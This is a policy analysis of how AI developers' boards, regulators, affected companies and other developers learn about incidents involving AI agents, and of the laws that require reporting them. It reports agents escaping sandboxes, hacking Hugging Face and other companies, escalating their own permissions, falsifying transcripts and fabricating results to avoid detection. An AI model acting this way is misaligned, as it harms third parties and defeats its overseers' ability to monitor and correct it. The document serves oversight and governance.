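OpenAI has the most elaborate structure. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds the models. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), the company must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these arrangements when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. They also obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider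 only its mission, not investors' returns, when deciding safety and security matters.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter was describing his own committee, and the details of the delays are not public.

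The committee is weaker on information. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. Technical advice therefore reaches the directors through the leadership. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company, and the committee's members are part-time. It also noted that the foundation and the company shared all their directors except Kolter.

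That changed a little when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who will sit on the committee but attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He can read a chain-of-thought transcript as well as anyone at OpenAI, and few directors could make better use of an investigator's report. He also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, and has agreed to recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

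During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's managers kept the committee informed. In July OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new restrictions in its research systems and their impact, and promised to go through the finished review with it. Neither OpenAI nor METR has said publicly that the committee received METR's private report or met the people who wrote it. The committee may have done both, in which case OpenAI could answer much of the criticism of its governance by saying so.

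Anthropic divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to choose a growing share of the directors, rising to a majority. The trustees can change who supervises management, but they do not run the company or approve its models. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic committed to sharing its main decisions about capabilities and safeguards with both the board and the trust. That would be a natural route for an investigator's conclusions, although the commitment covers Anthropic's own decisions, not outsiders' findings. Anthropic's stock-exchange listing has also brought in rules on independent directors and audit committees, but these were written mainly for financial reporting.

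At the other three developers, founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold it together at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg holds it at Meta, and Elon Musk holds it at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each board can in principle dismiss its chief executive, but Zuckerberg and Musk are the chief executives of their companies and could respond by replacing the board. SpaceX also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas now lets many large companies prevent shareholders who own less than 3% of the company from suing on its behalf.

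| Developer | Who could receive a report | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; foundation board; company board | Committee can stop a release; foundation can remove directors | Mostly the same people on both boards; no known oversight staff |
| Anthropic | Board; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board can replace managers; trust chooses directors | Trust has no direct say over models |
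| Alphabet | Board and its committees | Board can replace managers | Two founders control the vote |
| Meta | Board and its committees | Board can replace managers | Chief executive controls the vote |
| SpaceX | Board | Board can replace managers | Chief executive controls the vote; Texas law |

There is no public record of any of these bodies receiving investigators' findings directly in 2026. The gap matters beyond OpenAI because, according to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after staff mistakenly left the models without proper isolation. The public doesn't know what either company's board heard about those cases. Any director could have read METR's published report, but reading it privately gives a director no chance to question the investigators and doesn't put the findings on the board's agenda.

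### OpenAI's internal reviews since the incident

OpenAI has rebuilt much of its internal reporting since the summer. Under a process it announced in September, any employee can flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and safety and alignment teams decide how to handle it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI intends to disclose the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

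OpenAI has also changed how it authorises research. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It wants this documentation to develop into a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, every research job involving agents needed a link to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central system, Control Room, checks each job's authorisation and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes these precautions together, from early research to public release.

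These changes should help prevent another failure like the one on 27 June. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. There is also some evidence that managers will stop work without being forced to, even under deadline. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

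When OpenAI described its new protocol for misbehaving models, it did not specify when directors must be told about an incident. It promised to settle which teams must respond and who can pause work, notify affected companies or approve a restart. The appeal route for overruled employees ends with senior leadership, although California has a separate rule on passing staff concerns to directors.

A safety case is also unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment that the agents escaped from in July, and its staff presumably believed it was secure. When one group of managers writes a safety case and another approves it, directors have no outside view of whether it is right. Directors who had read investigators' conclusions about the last incident could ask some hard questions about it.

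### When the board is part of the problem

Most directors could not judge METR's findings for themselves. They would struggle to tell whether a passage of clipped machine reasoning shows an intention to deceive, and the investigators were sometimes unsure too. This supports direct reporting more than it undermines it, because directors without technical knowledge have to rely on someone's explanation, and if they never meet the investigators, they will rely on the managers'. Some of the most important questions also aren't technical. A director can ask why testing resumed on 7 July, or who knew about the message board at that point, without understanding reinforcement learning.

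Shared interests are harder to deal with. Directors may own shares, hope for a successful launch or do business with the developer. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two directors OpenAI added after its restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. A report to the board of Meta or SpaceX would put the facts on record and might embolden an independent director, but expecting the board to overrule a chief executive who controls its election would be unrealistic. The case for direct reporting is therefore strongest where a body outside the company's board can act, such as OpenAI's foundation or, less directly, Anthropic's trust.

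In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that he had given them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. If she is right, the board could not tell how well those processes worked, because it relied mainly on Altman for information about them. The dismissal was also a severe test of whether the board could act. Altman returned within five days, after 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online history of the company.

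The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they gave staff and investors almost no evidence for their decision and could not sustain it. An independent report might have given them evidence to present, but it might equally have made no difference, since many employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

The review that followed illustrates a different weakness. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They reported to two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. According to the summary, his dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace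 of development, and his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Toner's account, given two months later, fits poorly with the summary, though the summary may still be fair. Outsiders cannot see how the lawyers dealt with her complaint about safety information. The investigators in this case reported directly to the board, as the argument for direct reporting recommends, but almost everyone else learned only what the company chose to publish. A board that receives conclusions can act on them, but it can also suppress them, and the managers it supervises may welcome that.

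### Internal audit as another route

A developer could also get independent findings to its board by employing people whose job is to report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) proposes this for AI companies, using a model common in banking and other industries. The first line is the research and product teams, who manage the risks their own work creates. The second is risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those teams. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board.

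Internal auditors would have some advantages over METR. They are at the company all year, and they can read confidential logs without negotiating access or redactions. They could also have examined subjects outside METR's scope, including why the warnings of May and June led to no action. Their weakness is that they are employees, whom the company pays and may later promote into the departments they audit. They may also lack the skills to investigate a frontier model.

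Schuett describes other problems with the model. When several groups are responsible for a risk, each may assume that another is dealing with it. Risk staff may also unknowingly see only what the product teams choose to show them, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, though their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

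When Schuett wrote, the large technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but smaller AI labs did not appear to have adopted the three-line model. OpenAI has since moved away from a strong second line in at least one respect, by breaking up the central team that assessed catastrophic risks and moving work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The best argument for doing so, given in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and then forget them. Analysts who work beside the engineers may well notice more, but they will also answer to the managers whose work they assess, so the board has a greater need for someone who does not.

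Internal auditors and outside investigators can do different parts of the job. Schuett's model already includes outside assurance providers who report to the board alongside the internal auditors. After an incident like July's, METR or a similar group could tell directors what the agents did and how far to trust the evidence. Six months later, after the investigators have left, internal auditors could check whether managers have made the repairs they promised.

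## Why should regulators, affected companies and other developers hear them too?

A well-informed board can stop its own company from repeating a mistake, but it has much less reason to help outsiders harmed by it. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so under Delaware law their directors must weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But the directors owe those people no duty, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board balances these interests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no right to any information from OpenAI's directors.

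AI agents can harm people who have never dealt with the developer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed, and the model used credentials taken from that company to get further into its systems. A board could have protected its own company by fixing the test and saying nothing, but the security company would then have gone on trusting leaked credentials.

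Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to be liable for the damage their models cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liability would give directors a stronger reason to protect outsiders, but victims cannot claim against a developer until they know whose model was responsible, and often only the developer can tell them.

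### Who knew what at Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but that it did not know which model powered them. OpenAI's technical report describes the rest of the events.

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
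| 16 July | Announces the intrusion, having told law enforcement | Has not connected its agents with any break-in |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, a customer worried about its own data | Still sees no connection |
| 19 July | Still does not know who attacked it | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | Learns that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored |
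| 21 July | Works with OpenAI on the investigation | Tells the public |

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders found the credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the address of an internal OpenAI server, which may not have meant much on its own.

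Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's help to stop the attack. It closed the holes, rebuilt the compromised machines and used an AI model to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. But it lacked information from the attacker's side, so it could not tell whether a criminal group had its credentials and might sell them, or whether the attacker would return. OpenAI's records showed where the agents had put some of what they took, and METR's finding that the agents were mostly looking for clues about a test's scorer made a criminal motive much less likely.

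An earlier warning might have helped more. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research run found Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and used them to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. But if OpenAI had recognised and reported the activity at the time, Hugging Face could have cancelled those tokens and started looking for similar behaviour more than six weeks before the attack.

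On 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams customarily tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its product, but they have no comparable custom for telling outsiders that a developer's agents have learned to find and use such flaws.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Unlike Hugging Face, the companies that Claude had entered did not know that anyone had broken in. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest dating from April. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

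Anthropic notified the three victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious case, Claude had got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic's response is the best evidence that other developers should hear about incidents. It already had the transcripts, but it searched them for this problem only after OpenAI, a competitor, admitted to an incident. If OpenAI had told only its board, the victims might still not know.

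The episode is weaker evidence for sharing investigators' full conclusions, because Anthropic needed only OpenAI's first short notice to start searching. Conclusions help more when a developer is deciding how to search. On 26 August, a month after Anthropic had relied on transcripts for its first search, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Nothing suggests that Claude falsified any of Anthropic's transcripts, but a developer planning a similar search would now know to check transcripts against another record.

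A search that finds nothing is also worth reporting. In August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If developers report only the searches that find something, others will overestimate how common the problem is.

### Incidents across the industry

Two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned, but METR had gathered wider evidence before the summer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves extra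 permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. METR (2026) rated incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it did to avoid detection.

OpenAI's agents did all of these things again in July, on a much larger scale. No single board could have compiled METR's list, because each normally sees only its own company's incidents. However, the list did not prevent the July attack. OpenAI had contributed to the report, but its on-call staff still let the ExploitGym test continue after the 27 June alert.

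The count of 44 is also not a failure rate or a sound basis for ranking the companies. Participants could withdraw without public mention and redact their own confidential information. METR tried not to invite comparisons between participants, partly because it depends on good relations with them. A regulator would want those comparisons and would have to get the information another way.

Government testers have also had incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), whereas Anthropic had believed its own tests were offline. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the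 think tank IST, puts this incident at the same level of IST's loss-of-control scale as the OpenAI and Anthropic ones, and notes that the agent in the British test had used social engineering.

METR's president drew on this wider record in September, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). According to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026), Painter asked companies and the federal government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He also warned that agents often work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. If several developers build similar monitors, they may all miss the same thing.

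### What developers gain by pooling what they see

A simple calculation shows why one developer's experience is a poor guide. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of seeing a particular failure in a given quarter, and that the chances are independent. The chance that none of them sees it is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The chance that at least one sees it is therefore

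1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A developer that relies on its own records has a 20% chance of learning about the failure that quarter. If all five share what they see, each has a 67% chance. Over a year, the chance rises to about 59% for a developer on its own and 99% for developers that share.

Failures at different developers are seldom independent of each other, because developers use similar training methods and often the same suppliers. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for leading AI developers, provided the environments in which Anthropic's three incidents took place. In one test, its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain and left internet access on. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, models from several of its customers then attacked the real site.

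Suppose that in 10% of quarters a shared fault makes all five developers see the failure, and that in the other quarters each has an independent chance of about 11%. Each developer still has a 20% chance overall, but the group's results change.

| | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Entirely shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer sees the failure | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| All five see it | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
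| If one sees it, chance that a particular other developer does too | 20% | 56% | 100% |

Developers whose failures are correlated tend to fail in the same quarters, which makes it less likely that any of them will get an early warning. But it also makes each warning more valuable. If failures are independent, hearing that a competitor has had the problem leaves a developer's own risk that quarter at 20%. If the failures partly share a cause, the news raises that risk to 56%, which is a good reason to stop testing and search the records.

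The calculation assumes that a developer notices a failure when it happens. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident, so a warning can also help a developer find a failure that has already happened.

### Why a count is not enough

Suppose three developers each report that a model broke into a real company during a test. If all three had used the same faulty scenario from Irregular, one repair would fix the problem, but a regulator who didn't know this might count three separate failures and conclude that the industry's models are getting out of control. Irregular argues that later disclosures by its customers concerned the same underlying problem as Anthropic's. It has an interest in keeping the count low, and a regulator could test its claim only by learning the cause of each incident.

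People can just as easily assume that similar incidents have the same cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that models had reached the internet from a test and broken into outside systems. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but staff had left a connection open by mistake, and Claude used it. Checking the network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not OpenAI's.

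Even Anthropic's three incidents differed. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends). That conclusion seems fair for the research model but too generous for Opus 4.7. Anthropic has asked METR for an outside review.

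Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that investigators need to tell such cases apart. Activity logs record the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions. System documentation and access help investigators learn how the developer trained the model, what standing instructions it had and how the surrounding code worked. Information about tools covers which ones the agent could use, what permissions it had and whether any tool was faulty or insecure. In Anthropic's case, logs showed that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, while information about the test environment showed the open connection. An investigator with only one of these sources would have blamed either the model or the network.

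Developers can also struggle to identify causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. A warning to test such changes together might have helped another developer avoid the same problem, whereas a report that a chatbot had become too agreeable would not have.

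### The 2024 proposal for reporting to government

Two years before the Hugging Face incident, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety information to government, to one another and to independent experts. The reports would cover near misses as well as actual harm, and would include the causes of each incident and the developer's response.

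Government would receive the most information, including details of developers' current and planned training runs that they would not show competitors. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information on risks, harms and safeguards. Kolt and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide what to share with this wider group, because a safety technique can also be a commercial advantage.

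They also propose a reciprocity rule, under which a developer receives reports only if it contributes its own. This would discourage companies from taking advice without giving any. The rule works less well for urgent warnings, because if a careless developer doesn't hear about a dangerous test, its refusal to join will harm the people its agents attack. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent warnings to everyone and keep the detailed lessons for members. The proposal also leaves out companies that an incident has harmed, which need facts about their own systems whether or not they develop AI.

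### Whether public posts and direct notice would do

Someone could accept all of this and still see no need to involve a regulator, because in July companies passed on the most useful information themselves. Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI recognised the connection and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI's public post prompted Anthropic to start searching. Publishing is also quick, and it reaches small developers that would never belong to a reporting scheme.

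Regulators might also struggle to use the reports or keep them safe. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, acknowledge that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do so. A government archive describing how agents break into real systems would be an obvious target for spies. Kolt and colleagues say government recipients need information security and technical competence, among other qualities, and expect these to take significant time and talent to build.

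An agency's lack of technical skill is a good reason not to send it 1,300 raw transcripts, but a weaker reason to withhold conclusions, because the investigators have already done the hardest technical work. An official can notice that three companies have blamed the same supplier without interpreting an AI agent's reasoning. Security is a more serious concern, but a regulator can usually learn what went wrong without receiving working attack methods.

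Public posts have a different weakness, because the developer decides what goes into them. Hawley complained to OpenAI that its reckless conduct was "merely what we know from what limited information you disclosed", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Early posts can also mislead unintentionally. On 21 July OpenAI wrote, in findings it labelled preliminary, that all the evidence suggested its models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. Other developers waited more than a month for METR's different explanation.

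Direct notice works only if the developer can identify the victims and contacts them promptly. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three victims when it published, and a developer may never learn who owns every machine that ran a package like Claude's. According to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics site. AI Central thinks the alarm over such incidents is overblown, so it had little reason to exaggerate the delay. A regulator that knew about an incident could ask whether the developer had told the victims, even if the law set no deadline.

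The US government has begun to set up a way for developers to report AI incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to practise on a copy of a government form had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for flagging breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. If the process collects only notices that incidents occurred, officials will know how many incidents developers have reported, but they will not be able to tell whether an incident was caused by a supplier's mistake or by a model ignoring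 its limits.

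## What must developers report today, and to whom?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, only two laws written for advanced AI might have required OpenAI to report the attack to a government. California officials decided that their state's law did not apply. The European Union's law was broader, but the European Commission could not yet fine a developer for ignoring it. New York and Illinois will add similar laws in January 2027. Officials do not automatically receive an outside investigator's conclusions under any of the four laws, and a notice of a few sentences satisfies the three American ones.

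### The four laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, less than a week before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois gives large developers another year to publish safety frameworks and arrange audits.

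The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to do so.

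| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code |
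| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Required content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Events, harm and response; root cause later |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

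California and Illinois also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York contents come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology. The American fines are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million in California, for the same failure.

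### How bad an incident has to be

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no physical harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour doesn't count.

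Under these thresholds, if criminals stole the weights of OpenAI's most capable model tomorrow but had not yet hurt anyone with it, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to tell California. OpenAI would not have to tell New York or Illinois next year either, because all three laws define a critical safety incident the same way.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise this part of the laws most sharply. They point out that if developers report only mass casualties and enormous losses, officials will learn little that they could not have read in the news. They also see the deception category as circular, because a developer has no duty to report until it knows that an agent deceived it and that the deception points to a greater risk of catastrophe, but it has to investigate to establish either.

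July's events support their argument. When they wrote, shortly after OpenAI's first announcement, nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood found the falsified transcripts only in mid-August, almost four weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A reporting duty that depends on proof of deception will often begin late, and a developer that doesn't look very hard may never have to report.

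Arnold and Llerena would require a brief notice for a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. This seems a better design, but it could produce many notices. California's attorney general has spoken of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, including the Hugging Face attack, and a small state office that received a notice of each would need some way to decide which deserved attention.

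The definition of a frontier model could also leave some incidents unreported. It rightly covers models that a developer never releases, but it depends on the amount of computing used in training, which usually only the developer knows. If a company learns to train equally capable models with less computing, those models could fall below the threshold.

### What the authorities learn

Arnold and Llerena's other main complaint is that existing laws require "little more than the date of the event and a brief summary". The legal texts support this. California's form has four items, and the description of the incident need only be "short and plain". A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to, so it could file a vague notice in the first two weeks and withhold everything investigators found later.

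| | Must anyone independent investigate? | Must the developer hand over an investigator's report? | Can the authority demand records or question staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | The emergency office cannot under SB 53; the attorney general can under other laws |
| New York | No | No | The attorney general can under other laws; the new state office may add rules |
| Illinois | No, but large developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | Only the auditor's report, on request | The attorney general can under other laws |
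| EU | No, but the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | Not automatically | It can demand documents and access to the model |

Illinois comes closest to requiring independent scrutiny. Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the one the governor signed, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check each year whether it was following its own safety framework. The framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could reasonably ask why staff had not acted on an alarm. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days and give officials the report on request. But such an audit tests compliance with a framework,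 and it may take place many months after an incident. New York's legislators considered something similar, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law has no third-party audits.

The EU's Code requires much more information. A developer that signed it must send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering what the model did, what led it to do so and which safeguards failed. METR wanted to investigate similar questions at OpenAI, but under the Code the developer does the analysis itself.

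The Code also requires a description of the material that documents the model's part in an incident. A developer wouldn't have to send the Commission a report like METR's unprompted, but would probably have to mention it in this description. The Commission could then use its powers under the Act to request a copy.

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement has received less attention, but after July the summaries could give the state more information than an incident notice would. However, the duty covers only assessments that the developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward a company for assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the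 assessments.

Most of this information will stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. The Illinois text has similar provisions, but its first summary isn't due until January 2029. The EU also binds its officials to confidentiality, but Arnold and Llerena point out that it can share information with other countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

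SB 53 does not give people harmed by an incident a right to any of this information. A developer could meet its reporting duty to the state without ever contacting a company that its AI agents had attacked.

### Staff concerns and the board

SB 53 does more for directors than for victims, because it gives some employees a way to reach the board. A large developer must let these employees anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The company must update whoever made the report each month on its investigation and actions. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report.

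The anonymous reporting channel is the only provision in SB 53 that brings bad news to the board, and it covers fairly few people. It is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who happens to find a message board used by agents may not qualify, and METR's investigators would not, because they were not employees.

A quarterly deadline is also slow for this kind of problem. If one of the responders who identified the message board on 27 June had been a covered employee and had reported it through the channel that day, OpenAI could legally have waited until the end of September to tell its directors, more than two months after the attack.

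SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from taking a well-founded concern to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee sues over retaliation and proves that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This may be the law's most useful protection for someone who has read an investigator's private report and thinks the company is ignoring it. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

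### What a listed developer must tell investors

Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, companies listed in the United States must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Alphabet and Meta have been subject to these rules from the start, and Anthropic became subject to them when it listed in November 2026.

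The SEC wrote its cybersecurity rules with hackers in mind, so they may not cover every serious incident caused by AI agents. A cybersecurity incident has to endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If agents took over a listed developer's research cluster, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July, that would probably qualify, because unauthorised activity can count even when nobody intended harm. If the agents instead broke into another company without affecting their developer's systems, the rules might not apply, however serious the break-in. The developer might still have to warn investors in its regular filings about possible lawsuits or lost business.

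The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It doesn't have to explain the cause or attach an investigation report, and it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US attorney general can delay disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety. An investigator's conclusions could still affect what the company can safely tell investors. If managers have read that agents can falsify their own records, a public assurance that the company's logs are reliable could mislead investors.

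Listed companies must also describe each year how their boards oversee cybersecurity risks. This gives investors some idea of who would be told about an incident, but doesn't show what those people were told when one occurred.

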